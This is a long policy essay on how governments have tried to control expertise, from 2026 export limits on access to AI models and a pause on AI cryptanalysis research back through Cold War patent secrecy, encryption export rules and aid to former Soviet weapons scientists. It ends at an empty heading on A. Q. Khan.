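The deemed-export rule is based on the assumption that a foreign engineer who sees a technology learns how to make something. A foreign customer who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, much as a client gets advice from a consultant, but learns almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. Commerce had used a rule about who may learn from American experts to decide who may consult an American model. The arms rules do control expert help, as a defence service, but Commerce was acting under the dual-use rules, which have no general equivalent. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's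 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border in such cases as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

Lawyers doubted that the old rule covered access to Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS had said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rule also exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Users of Fable 5 never see its source code or its weights. The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Distillation does transfer skill, but it requires bulk use, and an order aimed at bulk use would not have needed to cut off foreign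 users who asked only a few questions.

The argument differs for Anthropic's foreign engineers because some of them work with the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay concedes that access to weights probably is a release of technology. For those employees, the order was close to an ordinary deemed-export control, although it covered all nationalities at once.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that BIS had concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS had none. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered a much wider group, including British civil servants and Canadian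 paralegals. Such private letters usually concern dealings with specific companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

No court settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once the models were available again.

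The procedure also involved much less review than a licence application for a single foreign engineer. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no such review took place before the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require one. He also said companies now knew that, if they did not cooperate voluntarily, BIS had tools to limit the spread of models.

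Officials can review one engineer's CV before granting a licence, but they cannot do this for every user of a product with hundreds of millions of users, so in practice a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone. Customers could not easily block only their foreign staff either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a foreign employee might reach the model indirectly, through a sales tool or an AI agent that sent requests to it.

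The Commerce Department has since returned to controlling hardware. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. It also removed the control category for model weights, which the previous administration created and the current one never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

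### What suspicion cost American science

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the June order would push many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. The order lasted less than three weeks, which may have been too short to have that effect. Better evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022.

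The US Justice Department's China Initiative first focused on trade secret theft, then moved towards universities, where prosecutors charged scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from the American agencies that funded their research. *MIT Technology Review* assembled a database of 77 cases in 2021, of which only 19 included a charge of stealing trade secrets or economic espionage. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

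One of the academics was Anming Hu, an engineer at Roth's old university. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from NASA, in what he wrote on forms, that he held a post in Beijing, not of sharing controlled military data as Roth had. In September 2021, after a jury failed to agree, Thomas Varlan, the judge who had sentenced Roth, acquitted Hu for lack of evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, ran a parallel search for undisclosed foreign ties. The journal *Science* reported that by early 2023 the NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. Most were Asian. Some had broken serious rules, such as those against holding two full-time posts, but the NIH did not have to prove its suspicions in court.

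Fear spread far beyond the people under investigation. Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. The University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at 83 universities in 2021. They found that 51 per cent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the others.

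Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on papers by scientists of Chinese descent to track their moves. Of those who left the United States in 2010, 48 per cent went to mainland China or Hong Kong, compared with 67 per cent in 2021. Chinese universities became much richer and better over those years, so the Initiative can have caused only part of the rise.

Publication studies handle this problem better because they compare similar scientists before and after 2018. Ruixue Jia and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, the productivity of scientists who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when papers were weighted by influence. The drop was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners.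 The pandemic could also explain the drop, because China's borders stayed closed longer than most countries' did.

Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues studied the wider effects of US-China tension in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). Between 2016 and 2019, students with Chinese names became 16 per cent less likely to take a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The study also linked anti-Chinese feeling to a fall of 2 to 6 per cent in the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States.

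Chinese research also suffered, which matters if the aim was to slow China down. Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors with those whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. After the Initiative began, the first group's papers had less impact and their co-authors were less distinguished. Flynn and colleagues found that researchers in China cited American science less but were no less productive on average. The harm to China may therefore have fallen on a well-connected minority. Most of these scientists were doing work they meant to publish, which the export rules deliberately exempt.

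### The government's case

People did steal American trade secrets for China's benefit. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, then asked him for details of the company's jet-engine fan blades. The FBI took over the correspondence, lured Xu to Belgium and had him extradited. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola and another company, was sentenced to 14 years for stealing formulas for coating drinks cans. The formulas had cost their owners nearly $120 million to develop, and she meant to use them in a Chinese venture with state backing.

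In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. The number of cases opened is a poor measure of theft because many lead nowhere, and convictions undercount it because some thieves return to their home countries before anyone notices.

Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the Initiative, said he had found no bias in the department's decisions. But he thought that grouping the cases under China's name had created a damaging impression that the department applied lower standards in cases against people with Chinese ties. The strongest cases did not need the label, since agents had arrested Xu seven months before the Initiative began, and a jury convicted Google's Linwei Ding under a 1996 economic espionage law four years after it ended.

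## Secrecy orders and limits on publication

American export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish, but three other legal tools restrict publication. Two of them can apply to people who have never worked for the government or seen its secrets.

| | Born-secret information | Patent secrecy order | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone with information about nuclear weapons or about making their fuel | Anyone who applies for a patent | People who agreed to it, usually to get access to secrets |
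| Who decides | Energy Department | Patent Office, on a defence agency's advice | The agency whose secrets the person saw |
| What the expert may still do | Share it with people the department has cleared | Use the invention privately and offer it to the government | Publish what the agency approves, and sue over the rest |
| Penalty | Up to life in prison for intending to harm the country | Up to two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and loss of the patent | Loss of clearance and earnings, and prosecution if secrets come out |

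The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design even if nobody has marked it as classified. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home may not tell a friend about it until the Energy Department releases the information. The department can also ask a court to forbid publication in advance.

Patent examiners show sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency objects to disclosure, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 limits each order to a year, but the agencies can keep renewing it. Inventors can appeal and seek compensation. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports 1,171 orders between 2005 and 2015, out of 5.8 million applications.

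Review before publication rests on a contract. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that he must hand over his profits because he had promised to submit his writing for review before publishing it.

### The Progressive case

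In 1978 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, set out to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. He read encyclopedias and public reports, toured weapons plants and questioned scientists. He correctly concluded that an ordinary atomic bomb inside the weapon gives off intense radiation, which squeezes a separate package of fusion fuel before the explosion blows the fuel apart.

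*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The Energy Department obtained a draft, and the government sued. On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would damage the freedom of the press.

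The lawsuit made other people curious. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

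By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was largely right. His article had been an amateur's guess until then, and it got some details wrong.

Nobody has shown that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. Five countries already had one, and any other would first have needed a working atomic bomb and the plutonium or uranium to make it. The lack of visible harm is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to publish secrets that a reader could use with only a computer.

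No appeals court ruled on the case, and it remains unsettled whether the government may keep secret what a private person works out alone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. They expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Judge Warren thought the government had met that standard for the hydrogen bomb. The standard would be harder to meet for a paper on a cheaper way to train AI models, since most uses of the method would be harmless and any catastrophe would depend on what other people did later.

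### What wartime patent secrecy cost

During the Second World War the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, on roughly one in 25 applications. They covered subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Staff from four wartime agencies reviewed the applications. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted one, and inventors had no appeal. Most orders therefore stayed in force until the war ended. On 30 November 1945 the Patent Office cancelled nearly all of them, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear inventions.

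Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, used this abrupt start and end to study how secrecy affects invention. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications from agency records and linked them to a file of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. This let him see whether companies changed what they patented after receiving many secrecy orders in a field. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for much longer.

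Companies that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. The effect was strongest among companies outside the wartime research effort, which had no government customer for inventions they could not sell elsewhere. Large companies suffered less. Gross also found signs that the chemical company Du Pont could not bring its secret inventions to market while the orders lasted. National Cash Register risked losing British patent rights because the American order forbade it to pursue an application there.

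Fewer patents need not mean fewer inventions, because a company that feared another order could keep its next idea as a trade secret. It is more worrying that later patents cited patents less often if they had been secret for a long time, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier draft of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940.

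The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross searched other patents and publications for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents, and found that the terms rarely appeared until after the war. Other wartime censorship may partly explain this, though, and a search of published text can't detect spying. In 1944 Julius Rosenberg gave Soviet intelligence a working proximity fuse, a device that sets off a shell near its target and one of the most closely guarded American inventions of the war.

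### The NSA and the universities

Cryptography was harder to keep secret because mathematicians don't need uranium or factories. Until the 1970s, the NSA did nearly all the serious American work in the field. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do it, now called RSA after their initials.

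In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineers' society IEEE that presenting cryptography research at international meetings might break the arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. MIT stopped mailing out copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers looked into the matter. Stanford's lawyers told Hellman they could defend him but were less sure about his students. At a conference that October he presented two students' papers while they stood beside him.

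Nobody was prosecuted, and RSA appeared in a journal in February 1978. But that year the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two encryption devices. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented one, and Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had invented the other, a voice scrambler. The inventors went to the press, and the Patent Office withdrew both orders within months.

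The NSA could also gain influence over research by funding it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it. He objected, fearing that the NSA could then classify his results, and the foundation later agreed to pay for the work.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal authority over publications in cryptography but got a voluntary arrangement, which a committee of academics and officials recommended in 1981 with Davida dissenting. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who refused faced no penalty.

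Many researchers cooperated, and the agency asked for few changes. But the arrangement worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who had stood beside Hellman. An outside reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Secrecy orders could also cover work that had already been disclosed. In 1987 the Patent Office imposed one on a method of proving identity that Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and lectured on abroad. The order required them to warn people who had heard about the method. The Patent Office lifted the order soon afterwards, reportedly with the NSA's help.

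### Encryption as a munition

Export law gave the government more power over encryption products than over papers. The State Department listed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms licence to sell an encryption program abroad, and the NSA advised on the application. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily get approval only for weak products, typically those with 40-bit keys.

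A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion, and ordinary computers can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long to find. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 computers to decrypt a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

Officials had trouble deciding what counted as a munition. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet, but they never charged him.

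Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1993 the State Department told him he needed an arms licence, even to publish his paper explaining the program. He sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999, but the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's ruling. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final answer. Mark and Scher therefore warn that *Bernstein* binds no later court. The panel had also excluded object code from its ruling, because object code instructs a machine rather than a reader.

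Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In 1998 a judge ruled against him, viewing source code mainly as a working device. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

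In 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, and let people post source code publicly if they notified the government. Foreign competition had made the old rules hard to defend. A 1999 survey by George Washington University researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

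### What the delay was worth

The pressure on academics caused very little delay. MIT held back the RSA paper for only a few months, and public cryptography research grew quickly throughout the dispute. The export rules had more effect, keeping many people abroad on weak encryption for most of the 1990s. Many Americans used it too, because companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product. What the NSA learned from reading weakly encrypted messages is still secret, so outsiders can't say whether the delay did more good than harm.

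Some of that harm came much later. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, 15 years after companies had stopped needing them. An attacker could make a browser and a website use such a key and then break it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites both secrecy orders and the old encryption rules as precedents for restricting AI research. They are reasonable precedents for the legal power to impose restrictions, but much weaker evidence that a government can hold back research, since the encryption rules limited what companies sold more than what mathematicians discovered.

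### The pause of 2026

According to VandeHei, AI companies began telling the NSA in the summer of 2026 that their models were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause. Reuters's sources, quoted by Geo News, say that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, that Google's nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI has also paused. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

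In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They defended testing models for this ability and argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

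Both accounts could be true. The companies may still test what their models can do but no longer look for new attacks, though neither company has said so.

The next day Reuters reported the NSA's proposals, including clearances and a first look at findings, but could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. None of the older tools fits the case well, because the born-secret rule covers nuclear information, a secrecy order needs a patent application, and the government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A clearance could fill the gap through a contract, since a cryptographer who signed a secrecy agreement to get one might, like Snepp, spend the rest of their life needing permission to publish.

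Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption is a special case and that the government is right to decide "who sees what when". There is a good argument for at least a short silence, because it gives defenders more time to move to the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer.

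Moving to the new encryption standards won't protect messages spies have already recorded. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, notes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now. This risk strengthens the case for keeping a known attack secret, but not for stopping the search for other attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) makes a similar distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it. Some post-quantum replacements for current ciphers need that testing too. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. Goldwasser judges that the new attack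 would need a quantum computer of astronomical size. That is reassuring, but people know it only because someone did the research. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Giving the NSA a first look at findings would interfere with research less than requiring clearances would. But the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it may want to keep a weakness secret for its own use. Castro points to Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating keys that the agency secretly influenced. The standards body withdrew it after Snowden's disclosures. Researchers who remember this may not trust the agency to pass on the weaknesses they report.

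### Independent rediscovery

The most common objection to the NSA's plan is that someone else will find the same weaknesses. Soghoian says in Geo News that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Earlier secrets suggest that others do eventually make the same discoveries, though it can take them years.

| Secret | Who had it first | Who found it again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a two-stage hydrogen bomb | American physicists, 1951 | Soviet physicists, 1954 | 3 years |
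| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, 1974, kept secret at the NSA's request | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, about 1990 | 16 years |

The list omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests. Rivals can also get the answer wrong. In 1940 Szilard and his colleagues withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got a wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher quote an official history that describes this as a benefit of secrecy. The history may overstate the benefit, because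 some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the test, and pure graphite would have been expensive.

Even a three-year gap would give most organisations time to replace their encryption, but the gap may be much shorter now. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately in recent months, although their statement does not say they found the same weaknesses. AI models can also try many more approaches than a few mathematicians could in the 1970s.

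On 2 December the NSA and American technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed. Defenders needed that warning, but it also gave rival laboratories abroad a reason to look for the weaknesses, much as the missing fission papers had alerted Soviet physicists.

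## Jobs and grants for weapons scientists

Exit bans, closed cities and secrecy orders work only if the state can enforce them. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia still had its weapons experts but could hardly pay them. Western governments feared that a bomb designer who could not support a family would sell his skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. They had no power to stop Russians from leaving, so they tried to make staying attractive.

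Ball and Gerber report in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* that state funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. At least one foreign government was trying to hire Russian missile specialists. In late 1992 Russian officers at a Moscow airport stopped a large group of them on their way to North Korea.

### How the Science Center chose and paid people

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre opened in Ukraine. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes how the two centres worked.

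A team of scientists wrote a proposal, for example for an anticancer drug or a way to clean up pollution, and submitted it through their institute to their own government. The government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had worked on weapons. The centre then passed it to the countries that supplied the money. American officials read about 1,000 proposals a year. They usually turned down teams in which fewer than half the members were senior weapons scientists. They also rejected anything with a military use, such as one team's plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. For one meeting in March 2001, the officials reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 that met their criteria and funded 31.

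The centres paid scientists directly into their bank accounts. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

Centre staff, most of them Russian or Ukrainian, spent a day at the institute at least once during each project. They interviewed scientists in private and compared their timesheets with the accounts. Pentagon auditors made 84 further checks in 1999 and 2000. The worst offence the Ukrainian centre had found was a scientist charging for days he had spent in hospital, and he paid the money back.

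Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice and could examine only the project itself. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists worked 100 days or less on American-funded projects. Nobody checked what they did for the rest of the year, and the agreements allowed those in Russia to keep working on nuclear weapons.

How much this matters depends on what the grants were for. If the aim was only to stop defections, the programme had succeeded, because a designer who still worked at Sarov was not working in Iran. But it was also helping to keep Russian weapons institutes open. Lincoln Daily News (2011) quotes one critic who thought this had probably undone any good the aid did, and another person who thought the institutes posed little threat to the United States compared with weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea.

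The programme also missed many people. By the end of 2000, American money had reached about 9,700 of the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists who were in the Soviet Union when it collapsed. Four biological institutes under the Russian Defence Ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the United States could not reach some of the scientists who worried it most.

### The Nuclear Cities Initiative

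Grants ended when projects did, so in 1998 the United States and Russia began the Nuclear Cities Initiative to create lasting civilian jobs. It started in three of the ten closed cities, Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk. Russian officials said the ten cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs. In its first two years the initiative employed about 370 people, most of them part-time, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001).

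About 70 per cent of the $15.9 million spent by then had stayed in the United States, mostly at the Energy Department's laboratories. Around half of the 26 projects paid for such things as medical equipment and school exchanges, and were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. A computing centre in Sarov supplied about 40 per cent of the work. Its part-time programmers also worked on weapons at the design institute, which paid them a salary.

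The most promising project was at Avangard, a warhead factory in Sarov that had also been designing kidney dialysis machines for ten years. *Accessing the Inaccessible* (Ball, 2001) reports that the factory moved its concrete perimeter back more than a mile, which freed four weapons buildings for making dialysis parts with a Western company. But Russia's atomic ministry limited how many foreigners could visit and how often, and was slow to approve each visit. A company cannot run a production line if its engineers must wait days for permission to repair it. The initiative ended in September 2006, when the two governments did not renew their agreement.

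The Energy Department ran another programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired former Soviet institutes with American companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 of the programme's projects. Of these people, 54 per cent had not claimed any weapons experience, and 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists. The department claimed to have created 2,790 lasting jobs, but it relied on reports from the companies and institutes. Officials at one institute could account for only 160 of the 350 jobs the department had counted there.

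By then a senior Russian atomic official was saying that Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that could pay their own staff, yet the Energy Department was still funding 17 of them. Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some institutes in the Energy Department's programme were supplying technology and expertise for a nuclear power plant that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Scientists at those institutes did not have to emigrate to work for Iran, because their employer had a contract there. Russia left the Science Center in 2015, and the center's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

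### Did grants change scientists' plans?

Deborah Ball, an analyst at an American weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. Twenty-one per cent said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among those who had not. Half the sample had received grants, which implies a total of 18 or 19 per cent rather than 21, so the figures for the two groups may be adjusted estimates.

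Ball and Gerber concluded that the programmes worked. But scientists who win Western grants may have differed from those who don't to begin with. A chemist with friends in California is more likely to get a Western grant and less likely to want to live in North Korea. The State Department also paid for both the survey and many of the grants, so recipients had a reason to answer reassuringly.

The survey also missed the most important group, the atomic ministry's bomb designers, because the ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) nonetheless describes the respondents as weapons scientists. Past weapons work made no difference to respondents' answers, so the designers might have answered much like everyone else.

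Stronger evidence that grants change careers comes from a private programme. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to any former Soviet scientist in basic research who had published three papers in leading journals since 1988. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) used this rule to compare otherwise very similar scientists. For example, a physicist with papers from 1988, 1990 and 1992 qualified, but one with papers from 1987, 1990 and 1992 did not.

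The grant more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cutoff later published. It also raised the share still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from about half. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because scientists just above the cutoff were only 15 percentage points more likely to receive the grant than those just below it. Ganguli (2017), the published version, also found that the grants doubled publications and kept people in science.

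The grants had mixed effects on emigration. In Moscow, the $500 grant made scientists less likely to move abroad, but elsewhere it had no clear effect. Soros also gave some leading scientists $1,000 to share with their research teams. This seems to have helped the leaders emigrate, probably because it kept them productive enough for a foreign university to want them. Many of those who left went to the United States, Israel or Europe, which would not have troubled the governments that backed the Science Center. None of these grants went specifically to weapons scientists.

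### Why so few left

Few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for countries the West feared. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* discusses where new nuclear states found their staff, if not among unemployed Soviet experts. Grants alone probably don't explain why so few are known to have left. The State Department thought that all the funders together had reached about half of the senior weapons scientists. If the other half had been waiting for an offer from abroad, more of them should have left.

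The scientists had other reasons to stay. Bunn and colleagues credited patriotism, and most of the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of controls on weapons researchers who wanted to work abroad. Many had families, spoke no Persian or Korean, and could earn more by going into business in Russia. Some were still coerced into staying, like the missile specialists at the airport. GAO told Congress, in testimony also called *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that it is inherently difficult to tell how aid affects scientists' motives.

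Some help to foreign weapons programs may also have gone unnoticed. In 2011 United Nations inspectors reported strong signs that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop the kind of explosives used to set off a nuclear bomb. Journalists identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked at Snezhinsk for decades and in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. He said he had only taught Iranians to make tiny diamonds with explosives.

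Experts could also teach foreigners without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that the danger had shifted from emigration to the training of foreigners in former Soviet institutions. In 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg, citing national security. Grants did little to prevent such teaching, since a lecturer could accept one and still teach.

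### What a departing scientist can carry

A defector can bring ideas, memories and perhaps some documents. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what else a nuclear state needs, including uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

Even the knowledge needed to design a nuclear weapon is hard for a scientist to take elsewhere. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, which they summarised in The Independent. The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected the hard part to be making plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff,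 many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

Britain's experience suggests that building a bomb takes skill as well as knowledge of the design. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the design of the Nagasaki bomb in detail. Yet Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took almost six years to test one, while Los Alamos had needed 27 months. Britain also had to build reactors to make its plutonium, so a lack of skill explains only part of the difference.

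MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented", because if the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft. However, Los Alamos began without any experienced bomb designers, so losing the skill would delay a determined state but probably not stop it.

If the skill belongs to working teams, it could have faded as people left for banks and shops and the teams broke up. Grants that paid scientists to stay at their institutes may have preserved it. GAO reports that American officials considered whether a grant might keep a weapons institute running. They also preferred to fund senior scientists, whom they thought more dangerous than technicians, although research on tacit knowledge suggests that technicians hold much of the practical skill. But withholding grants was also risky, because an embittered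 member of a disbanded team could have gone to Iran.

Biological weapons may depend even more on experience, because microbes react to small changes in handling. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a state can collect the right information and expertise and still fail. For her later book of the same title, she interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it sent experienced people as well as written procedures, and they still needed several years to get production working. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough without the workers' accumulated experience.

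Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses management, because compartmentalisation stops staff from learning from one another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 caused no known infections, partly because it was a harmless vaccine strain.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 show the limits of this argument. If Bruce Ivins sent them, one experienced scientist working alone killed five people. He already had the skill, the bacteria and a good laboratory, and he did not need to teach anyone or produce a large quantity.

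### A. Q. Khan

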